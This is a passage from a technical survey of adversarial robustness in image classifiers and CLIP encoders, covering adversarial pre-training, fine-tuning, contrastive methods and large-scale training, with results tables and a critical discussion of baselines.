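2. Adversarially train a network to sort them into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attack is *untargeted*, which means that any wrong class counts as a success.
3. Replace the last layer with one for the target task's classes.
4. Adversarially train the whole network on the target task for 5 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001. Training from random weights took 100 epochs and started at a rate of 0.1.

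The test was a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the whole gain came from more stable predictions. The share of correct predictions that stayed correct under attack rose from 52% to 66% on CIFAR-10 and from 41% to 57% on CIFAR-100. Robust self-training with web images, by contrast, also raised clean accuracy.

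### What the gain depends on

Hendrycks and colleagues report that pre-training with no attack, or with a targeted one, did not give substantial robustness. Earlier work on ImageNet had often used targeted attacks, which push each image towards one chosen wrong class. These attacks are probably too easy to resist, because with 1,000 classes a random target is usually very different from the true class. The target for a picture of a spaniel, for example, is more likely to be something like a teapot than another breed of dog, so training rarely tests the boundaries where the network is weakest.

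Related classes mattered much less. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10's, mostly dog breeds, and repeated the procedure on a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points, and some of that loss may be due to having about 15% fewer images. They conclude that training on more natural images improves robustness whether or not the images show the target classes. In robust self-training, by contrast, random Tiny Images gave almost no gain. Self-training assigns wrong labels to irrelevant images, such as a picture of a teapot, whereas pre-training uses their correct labels.

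Much of the robustness is in the features, the numbers that the network computes before its last layer. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the earlier layers as learned from ImageNet and adversarially trained only the last layer on the target task. Robust accuracy was 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the baselines trained from random weights. Training the whole network added 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100.

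### Was the baseline fair?

The 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 is relative to a network that had overfitted. The baseline figures are also identical to those Mądry and colleagues published, so they probably come from the network in that paper, which had a slightly different design and was trained against a seven-step attack instead of a ten-step one.

Early stopping is a much stronger baseline. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, with the same 28-layer design as Hendrycks and colleagues', reached 57.7% under a slightly weaker attack. Pre-training on a million ImageNet photographs therefore shows little or no advantage in robust accuracy over stopping at the right time. In a much stronger test by outside researchers, the pre-trained network scored 52.9%. On CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues found that robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by 6.7 points, nearly three quarters of the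 9.2 points gained from pre-training.

Five epochs of fine-tuning at a low learning rate act as a form of early stopping, because the network has little time to memorise the target images. Hendrycks and colleagues argue similarly that, in ordinary training, a network trained for a long time on wrong labels memorises them, whereas a pre-trained network needs only brief fine-tuning and so avoids most of the damage. Some of the gain in robustness may also come from the brevity of fine-tuning.

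A fair test would subject both networks to the same attack and use held-out images to choose when to stop training each one. Choosing the stopping point this way has since become the default in adversarial training, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

### Pre-training tasks that need no labels

In *self-supervised learning*, a network learns from tasks whose answers come from the images themselves. For example, one can rotate a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle. Texture is often not enough to determine the angle, so the network has to learn about shape.

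Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added this question to adversarial training instead of using it beforehand. The network has a second output layer for the rotation, and the loss on an attacked image x′ is

$$L(\theta,x',y) + \lambda\cdot\frac14\sum_{r} L_{\mathrm{rot}}\big(\theta, R_r(x'), r\big)$$

where $R_r$ rotates the image by r degrees, $L_{\mathrm{rot}}$ is the loss for naming the rotation, and λ is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, without any extra images, robust accuracy rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. Letting the attack also target the rotation answer made little difference, so the gain came mainly from the extra question.

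Adding the rotation question to TRADES improved it by only 1.2 points. As with pre-training, the gain was large over plain adversarial training without early stopping but small over a stronger method, so the rotation question may work partly by limiting overfitting.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, used self-supervised tasks for pre-training. Besides rotation, they tried Jigsaw, in which the network works out how someone has shuffled the pieces of an image, and Selfie, in which it picks the patch that fills a gap. They pre-trained on CIFAR-10's own images and then fine-tuned on the same images with labels. Each range below covers the three tasks:

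| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole network, adversarial | 47.2% |
| Ordinary | Whole network, adversarial | 50.4–51.0% |
| Adversarial | Whole network, adversarial | 49.6–51.1% |
| Adversarial | Later layers only, adversarial | 32.6–45.1% |
| Adversarial | Later layers only, ordinary | 2.7–18.2% |
| Adversarial | Whole network, ordinary | 0% |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. When the whole network was adversarially fine-tuned, ordinary pre-training worked as well as adversarial pre-training, which seems to contradict the ImageNet result. The length of fine-tuning may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, long enough to build robustness from scratch, while Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for only 5 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. *Robust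 Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) supports this explanation. It finds that networks with ordinary pre-training adapt to the new task only in the later epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, and sometimes end up close to random guessing. It proposes varying the perturbation budget during fine-tuning as a remedy.

Chen and colleagues' baseline has a problem too. They picked the epoch with the best clean accuracy from each run, but clean accuracy tends to keep rising after robust accuracy has begun to fall. They ended up with epoch 99 for the network without pre-training and epochs 45 to 60 for the pre-trained ones, so some of the 3-point gain may be due to robust overfitting in the baseline.

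They also tested whether more unlabelled images help. Increasing the pre-training set from 30,000 to 150,000 pictures from Tiny Images raised robust accuracy by only one point, from 49.6% to 50.6%. By contrast, 100,000 pseudo-labelled pictures from the same collection added at least 3 to 4 points in Carmon and colleagues' experiments.

### A contrastive objective, step by step

*Contrastive learning* is a self-supervised method that treats every image as a class of its own. The network learns to recognise two altered versions of one photograph as the same and to tell them apart from all other photographs. Such training already asks for features that stay the same when an image changes, so it is a natural place to add an attack. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, do this as follows:

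1. Make two random versions of each image, t(x) and t′(x), by cropping, flipping and changing colours.
2. Pass both through the network and a small additional network to get a list of 128 numbers, z, for each version.
3. Measure how well the network matches the pair, using the contrastive loss

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{\mathrm{pos}} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z_{\mathrm{pos}})/\tau}}{\sum_{\mathrm{pos}} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z_{\mathrm{pos}})/\tau}+\sum_{\mathrm{neg}} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z_{\mathrm{neg}})/\tau}}$$

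4. Run PGD on t(x) to find the change within the budget that raises this loss the most.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss, counting both t′(x) and the attacked image as matches for t(x). An additional term also pulls the attacked image towards t′(x).

In the formula, sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way. The positives are other versions of the same image, the negatives are versions of other images, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. If τ is 0.5, there is only one negative, and t(x) has a similarity of 0.9 to its match and 0.1 to the other image, the loss is 0.18. An attack that changes these similarities to 0.3 and 0.7 raises the loss to 1.17 and makes t(x) more similar to the other image than to its match. The attack needs no class label because it only has to make the network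 confuse one image with another.

After pre-training, one discards the small additional network and trains a linear layer on the labelled images, with all other weights fixed. On CIFAR-10, this gave 40.3% robust accuracy with the linear layer trained on clean images and 47.7% with it trained adversarially. Supervised adversarial training of the same network gave 44.5%, and TRADES gave 48.0%. Contrastive pre-training without an attack gave 0.6%.

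Kim and colleagues write that adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network improves on training from random weights, but their figures are mixed. On the smaller of their two networks, fine-tuning with plain adversarial training reached 40.8%, which is lower than the result without pre-training. Adding the contrastive loss during fine-tuning as well raised this to 49.7%.

### How contrastive pre-training compares

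Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, apply the contrastive loss twice, once to a clean pair and once to an attacked pair. The network keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, because mixing them lowered robust accuracy from 52.8% to 40.1%. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they picked each fine-tuned network by its robust accuracy on held-out images, which makes the comparison fairer:

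| Pre-training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| Selfie, adversarial | 80.1% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive, no attack | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| Contrastive, with attack | 82.2% | 52.8% |

Selfie gained 3.8 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment but only 0.5 here. The networks and the fine-tuning loss also differ, but the smaller gain would be expected if the earlier one came largely from an overfitted baseline. Adversarial contrastive pre-training still added 3.5 points. On a much larger network the gain shrank to 1.3 points, from 55.5% to 56.7%.

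Pre-training also makes fine-tuning faster, as He, Girshick and Dollár would have predicted. Jiang and colleagues' pre-trained network reached 47.4% robust accuracy after one epoch, and the network with random weights took 74 more epochs to reach the same accuracy. However, pre-training took 1,000 epochs, so it saves time overall only if people reuse the network for several tasks.

The gains were far larger when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues trained their pre-trained network on the few labelled images, used it to label the rest and then trained adversarially on everything. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels, robust accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for UAT++ without pre-training. With 1% (500 labels), it was 50.7%, compared with 30.5%. The pre-trained network had labelled 87% of the training images correctly, while the network without pre-training had labelled only 38% correctly.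 Pre-training therefore helped mainly by producing better pseudo-labels, which were also the main source of improvement in SNORD.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, tried to preserve the robustness gained from contrastive pre-training when the last layer is trained in the ordinary way. They attribute the difficulty to a mismatch of tasks, because pre-training teaches the network to tell individual images apart, while the classifier has to group them. Their method, AdvCL, therefore also trains the network to predict which of several clusters an image belongs to. The clusters come from another network's features and need no labels. They raised robust accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5%.

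A simpler change, attacking the full image during pre-training, helped more and raised robust accuracy from about 43% to 50%. Earlier methods attacked cropped and recoloured versions of an image, but a real attacker alters the full image.

Fan and colleagues also tested the earlier methods under AutoAttack, all on CIFAR-10 with the same network design:

| Pre-training | Last layer, ordinary: PGD | Last layer, ordinary: AutoAttack | Whole network, adversarial: AutoAttack |
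|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with labels | 44.4% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | 39.5% | 28.4% | 47.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 42.9% | 39.1% | 49.3% |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 42.6% | 49.8% |

Kim and colleagues' method lost 11 points under the stronger attack. AdvCL's 6-point lead over pre-training with labels shrank to less than half a point. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, all three label-free methods beat pre-training with labels by 1.7 to 3.6 points. So pre-training doesn't need labels, at least when both stages use the same images. These results don't show how label-free pre-training on ImageNet would compare with the labelled version.

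### How fine-tuning destroys robustness

Chen and colleagues got 0% robust accuracy when they fine-tuned the whole network in the ordinary way, even after adversarial pre-training. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, traced where the robustness is lost. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, reset its last few blocks of layers and retrained those on clean images. Resetting only the last block did no harm, but robust accuracy suddenly collapsed as they retrained more blocks.

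*CARTL* (2021) finds that when the network moves to a new dataset, retraining a few of the last layers improves both accuracy and robustness, because the old features do not fit the new task well. Retraining more layers further improves clean accuracy, but robustness falls to almost nothing.

Keeping all the features fixed preserves some robustness at a price. Shafahi and colleagues transferred an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 by training a new last layer on clean images. This gave 72.1% clean and 17.7% robust accuracy. To recover clean accuracy, they then trained the whole network with a penalty for changing its features:

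$$\min_{w,\theta}\; L\big(z_\theta(x), y, w\big) + \lambda_d\,\big\|z_\theta(x) - z_{\theta_0}(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $z_\theta(x)$ are the network's features, $z_{\theta_0}(x)$ are those of the original robust network, and $w$ are the weights of the last layer. All the training images are again clean.

| Penalty $\lambda_d$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1% | 0.6% |
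| 0.001 | 86.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Fixed features | 72.1% | 17.7% |

A penalty of 0.005 kept the robustness of fixed features and added 7 points of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy was still under 19%, far below the 45.8% from adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet as the source and a budget of 5/255, fixed features gave 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.1% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

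Transfer learning without adversarial training on the target task is more useful when target images are scarce. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 images per class. When there were very few images, keeping the ImageNet features fixed and training a new last layer gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning produced the more robust network, though it took about three times as long.

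### How much robustness can transfer

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves that the robustness of the features limits how much an attack can harm a linear layer on top of them. Suppose an attack can move an image's features by at most a distance $r$, and the linear layer has weights $w_a$ and $w_b$ for classes a and b. The attack can then change the difference between the two classes' scores by at most $\|w_a - w_b\|\,r$. If a's score exceeds b's by more than that, the attack cannot raise b's score above a's.

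Pre-training determines r, while training on the target task determines the weights and the lead. This explains why adversarial training also benefits the last layer, as Kim and colleagues found. Attacks during training push the layer to rely on features that move little, whereas training on clean images does not favour those features.

Two theoretical papers compare adversarial pre-training with ordinary pre-training. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) models images as combinations of a few hidden features. If each unit of the pre-trained network responds to only one hidden feature, the network's robustness carries over when a last layer is trained on clean data. Adversarial pre-training can produce such units, but ordinary pre-training can reach its lowest possible loss without them, and the resulting classifier is then not robust.

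*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that receives clean labelled examples of a new task as part of its input and never updates its weights. After adversarial pre-training, a sufficiently deep model approaches the best possible robustness on new Gaussian-mixture tasks without generating further attacks. The model can lose clean accuracy, even with unlimited data. As in the two-Gaussian model, the data are far simpler than photographs.

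In practice, high robustness after transfer still requires adversarial fine-tuning, according to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025). Pre-training reduces the computation needed, because a one-step attack is much more stable in fine-tuning than in training from random weights, where it fails at large perturbation budgets. Compared with PGD, fine-tuning with the one-step attack lost on average 0.39 points of robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, and took a quarter of the training time.

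Another way to save computation is to leave the pre-trained model unchanged. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) trains a separate network that cleans up each image before the model receives it. The training uses an adversarial contrastive loss, which the paper links mathematically to robustness on the labelled task.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers 231 models and seven ways of fine-tuning. It hypothesizes that pre-trained features start out fairly robust and that, as a model fits the new task, it gains accuracy by learning features that an attacker can easily reverse. Shafahi and colleagues' penalty table shows the same tradeoff between robustness and accuracy.

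The choice of pre-trained network also matters when fine-tuning is adversarial and short. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks many combinations of network, pre-training and loss after five epochs of fine-tuning the whole network. The top three all start from adversarial pre-training on ImageNet. They beat larger networks with ordinary pre-training and one network pre-trained on about two billion captioned images. This agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that adversarial pre-training is essential when fine-tuning lasts only five epochs. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still lists as an open question whether one can choose a robust pre-trained model without knowing the size and distribution of the target data.

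## Large-scale pre-training

Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained on about a million images. The largest collections now hold billions, but a larger dataset does not by itself make a network robust. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images without adversarial training, classifies 75% of ImageNet's test images correctly. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that its robust accuracy is 0%, even with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. How much a huge dataset improves robustness depends on whether adversarial training follows and whether that training also uses the huge dataset.

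### Ordinary pre-training alone

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 published models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Nobody had trained these models adversarially. They fall into three groups:

- Supervised models learned from class labels, on 1.2 to 14 million images.
- Self-supervised models learned mainly from the images themselves, in most cases on 1.2 to 142 million.
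- Image-text models learned to match images with captions, on 400 million to 22 billion.

The attacks were visible changes that leave the object recognisable, with no limit on their size. They included random shifts in colour and brightness, semi-transparent geometric patterns, noise and blur, and artistic versions of the same objects. Zimmerli and colleagues recorded the *attack success rate* (ASR), which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. For n training images, the fitted trend in percent is

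$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n$$

Ten times as many images therefore go with a success rate about 3 points lower. But large datasets usually go with large networks, and a second fit separates the two, with m for the number of weights:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} n - 12.53\,\log_{10} m$$

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the success rate by 13.5 points in the first formula, but by only 2 points in the second if the network stays the same size. Most of the apparent benefit of data seems to come from larger networks. This estimate is rough because the 36 models also differ in architecture and training.

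The choice of images may matter more than their number. The most robust model, with a success rate of 10.3%, was the largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The largest SigLIP models were almost as robust, but they learned from about 155 times as many images, taken from the web. Most CLIP models were less robust than the trend predicts, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of web data. However, DINOv2 also differs from these models in how it learns, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selection. More data nearly always made a given CLIP architecture more robust.

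The paper's abstract lists the training objective among the factors that matter more than scale, but its conclusion describes the objective's effect as limited. Average success rates were 34.3% for supervised, 28.4% for self-supervised and 27.9% for image-text models. The conclusion's claim is more plausible, because the supervised models had less data and were mostly smaller than the image-text models.

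These attacks are much easier to withstand than those used on adversarially trained networks. They are *black-box* attacks, made without access to the network's weights, and they don't search for the most harmful change. PGD and most of AutoAttack are *white-box* attacks, which follow the network's gradients to the most harmful change they can find. Image-text models, most of them versions of CLIP, kept about 72% of their correct answers under the visible changes made by the black-box attacks. Under Schlarmann and colleagues' white-box attack, one of these CLIP versions lost practically all its correct answers on all 14 datasets tested, although the changes were too small to see. The fitted trends therefore don't predict robust accuracy in the sense used for adversarial training, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

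Training a new last layer on another task does not remove a pre-trained network's vulnerability to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) finds that a network's vulnerability on ImageNet strongly predicts its vulnerability on the new task, as long as its features stay fixed.

A little training on altered images can make up for a lack of scale, even when the changes are visible. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, one of the weakest models in the comparison, for three epochs with geometric patterns on half of the images. On images with such patterns, it then came about as close to human accuracy as a medium-sized DINOv2. Its robustness carried over to patterns of other shapes and sizes, but not to new colours.

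### Ordinary pre-training before adversarial training

An ordinary network can still be a good starting point for adversarial training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, took networks already trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images and trained them adversarially on the same images. The budget was 4/255, which is usual for ImageNet. They used both ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack improved as follows:

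| Training | Small ConvNeXt | Small ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, from random weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| Adversarial, from an ordinary network, 50 epochs | 41.6% | 39.1% |
| ... with heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| ... and 300 epochs | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Across six network designs, starting adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points and clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points. Both training stages used the same images and labels, so the gains did not come from extra data. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times as large, gave no further benefit.

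Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to the difficulty of optimisation. Adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely, and a network that already classifies clean images well gets through the early stages more easily. Such a network can also cope with heavy augmentation, such as mixing two images. When they used heavy augmentation to adversarially train a ConvNeXt from random weights, training failed.

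The advantage may largely disappear with longer training. Singh and colleagues' best large ConvNeXt, which started from weights produced by ordinary training, reached 56.3% after 250 epochs. Another group's nearly identical network started from random weights and reached 55.8% after 300 epochs. The training recipes differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that starting from ordinary trained weights mainly saves time, as He, Girshick and Dollár argued about pre-training in general.

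Singh and colleagues also adapted their large ConvNeXt to the larger budget of 8/255 on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR-10, where it reached 93.6% clean and 58.2% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' best network, trained with selected Tiny Images, had lower clean accuracy (91.1%) but much higher robust accuracy (65.9%). Images similar to those in the target task thus seem to improve robustness more than a larger collection of general photographs, although the two networks also differ in design.

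The choice of pre-trained network matters more when the target dataset is small. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks on six small datasets, including images of cars, flowers and satellite views. Its scores combine accuracy on clean images, on images with noise or blur, and under AutoAttack with three kinds of perturbation budget. The best network was a large ConvNeXt pre-trained on ImageNet-22K (also called ImageNet-21K) with labels and without adversarial training. It averaged about 66% after 50 epochs of fine-tuning, while the best result after 5 epochs was about 41%.

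The adversarially pre-trained networks that led after 5 epochs ranked no higher than ninth after 50, so their advantage seems to disappear with enough fine-tuning. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to adversarial pre-training, because all five adversarially pre-trained networks used the smaller ImageNet-1K.

One comparison in the same benchmark keeps the design fixed and changes only the pre-training data. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning with the TRADES loss, a smaller ConvNeXt averaged:

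| Labelled images used in ordinary pre-training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 52% |
| ImageNet-22K | 50% |
| ImageNet-22K, then ImageNet-1K | 55% |

Ten times as many images did not help on their own, which agrees with Singh and colleagues' result.

The evidence on *masked-image pre-training*, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture, is only indirect. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* groups masked-image models with DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2. After 50 epochs, supervised networks ranked first to third and a ConvNeXt pre-trained with captions ranked fourth, ahead of all four networks in this group. This suggests that masked-image pre-training is a worse start than supervised training, but convolutional networks also did better than transformers overall, so architecture may explain part of the ranking. The group improved more with size than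 the supervised networks did, so its disadvantage could shrink in larger models.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

The main obstacle to adversarial training at this scale is its cost. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced it with a two-stage method called AdvXL:

1. Pre-train on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or less, with a weak attack of one or two steps. This stage processes hundreds of millions or billions of images.
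2. Fine-tune on images of 224 by 224 pixels with a three-step attack. This stage is much shorter. The largest networks then receive a last, brief round at 336 by 336.

Shrinking the images cut computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage made no difference. But the second stage is essential, because robust accuracy was 39.3% without it.

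The largest datasets have captions instead of class labels. To train on them, Wang, Li and colleagues take a text encoder, a network that turns a caption into a list of numbers, from an existing CLIP-style model and leave it unchanged. They train the image encoder with a contrastive loss like Kim and colleagues', but match each image to its caption instead of to a second version of the image. The attack alters the image to break this match.

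All the networks also used ImageNet-1K, so AdvXL is not free of task labels. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255 grew as follows:

| Network | Images added to ImageNet-1K | Images processed in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
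| ViT-L | LAION-400M (web, captions) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H (larger) | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (web, captions) | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The first two rows differ only in how varied the data is, because the network, the number of images processed and the computation are the same. Ten times as many different images added only 1.4 points. Training for longer on them added another 2.2, whereas longer training on ImageNet-1K alone had brought diminishing gains. The larger network was only 0.2 points better with ImageNet-1K but 2.2 points better with ImageNet-21K. More data, longer training and a larger network therefore helped more in combination. On CIFAR-10, however, Gowal and colleagues found that web images helped networks of different sizes about equally.

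The last row combines all three, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the billion images alone. DataComp-1B contains about 1.3 billion images, and the network processed each only about four times, which leaves little opportunity for robust overfitting.

The largest network, with a billion weights, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% clean accuracy. The previous best figures were 59.6% and 78.9%. If the new network had kept the same share of its correct predictions under attack as the old one, it would have reached 63.4%. About two thirds of the 11.4-point gain therefore came from more stable predictions, and the rest came from higher clean accuracy.

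The gain extends to perturbations that were not part of training. AdvXL trains only against a limit on each pixel value, but Wang, Li and colleagues also tested two limits on the change as a whole. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, these were 2 in the ℓ2 norm and 75 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all values:

| Limit on the attack | Best earlier network trained only on the pixel limit | AdvXL |
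|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value (ℓ∞) | 59.6% | 71.0% |
| Length of the whole change (ℓ2) | 56.2% | 70.4% |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 33.8% | 46.7% |

The final training run took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-sized images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken another 20 times as much.

### Making CLIP robust after training

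CLIP can classify images into classes for which it has had no labelled examples, which is called *zero-shot* classification. Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ turn images and text into lists of numbers of the same length, called *embeddings*. To classify an image x, one writes a prompt $t_k$ for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, $\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$. A robust image encoder would therefore be useful for many tasks without labels for any of them.

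*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) was the first paper to adapt CLIP for adversarial robustness. Its method, TeCoA, adversarially trains CLIP on ImageNet and scores each class by the image's similarity to that class's prompt. TeCoA raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points over the original CLIP, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Training requires labels for ImageNet but not for the other datasets.

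Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses of TeCoA. It trains the encoder only to match images to ImageNet's class names, so embeddings can shift in ways that harm performance on other classes. It also compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores their length, so training can change the length arbitrarily. Zero-shot classification doesn't depend on the length, but larger systems that take CLIP's embeddings as input do.

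Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays unchanged, and z is an attacked version of x. For each image, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. This is the target.
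2. Run ten steps of PGD to find the permitted change that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the target.
3. Update the new encoder to bring the attacked embedding back towards the target.

If the loss is close to zero, the new encoder gives clean and attacked images nearly the same embedding, which is close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The target works like a pseudo-label in robust self-training, since it comes from an accurate ordinary model and never changes. But it is a full embedding instead of a single class, so it preserves information about classes that nobody has named yet. Shafahi and colleagues' feature penalty looks similar, but it preserved existing robustness instead of creating it.

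Schlarmann and colleagues prove that keeping embeddings close also keeps the class scores close. For any text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

where $\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.5 of it. No similarity can then change by more than 0.1, and a class that leads all others by more than 0.2 stays first. The same argument works for an attacked image's embedding, since the inequality holds for any two lists of numbers.

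Fine-tuning lasted two epochs on ImageNet's images, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The test consisted of two of AutoAttack's four attacks at 4/255, and both methods below used that budget in training:

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0% | 73.1% | 0% |
| TeCoA (ImageNet labels) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
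| FARE (no labels) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Labels gave TeCoA an 11-point lead over FARE in robust accuracy on ImageNet. On the other datasets, FARE was about as robust as TeCoA and had 7 points more clean accuracy. This is likely because TeCoA's training focuses on the boundaries between ImageNet's classes, while FARE is trained to keep the embedding from changing in any direction. FARE's clean accuracy on these datasets was still 12 points below CLIP's. Training FARE at 2/255 halved that gap but lowered its robust accuracy at 4/255 to 20.5%.

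FARE preserves the embeddings, so an encoder trained with it can replace the original inside a larger system without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues did this in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. With the original encoder, attacks at 4/255 made LLaVA output a sentence the attacker chose, such as false financial news, in all 150 attempts. No attack succeeded with FARE or TeCoA encoders trained against perturbations of the same size, and FARE gave better image descriptions than TeCoA.

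Most successors keep the short fine-tuning stage and change the loss. Wang et al., in *Pre-Trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, add a penalty that keeps attacked images' features close to the original model's. They report average gains over the previous best method of 5 points in robust accuracy and 8.7 points in clean accuracy across 15 datasets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) gives more weight to attacked images that are difficult for the model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces the bare class names used in supervised fine-tuning with better text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies Schlarmann and colleagues' image training to larger CLIP models and also makes the text encoder robust to small changes in wording or spelling.

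### Image-text training with attacks from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspect that brief fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to ImageNet. They therefore trained an image-text model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B. Half of the captions came from the web and half from a captioning model. They first trained the text encoder without attacks, then froze it. The image encoder processed more than 5 billion images in three stages, with larger images and stronger attacks at each stage. This took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

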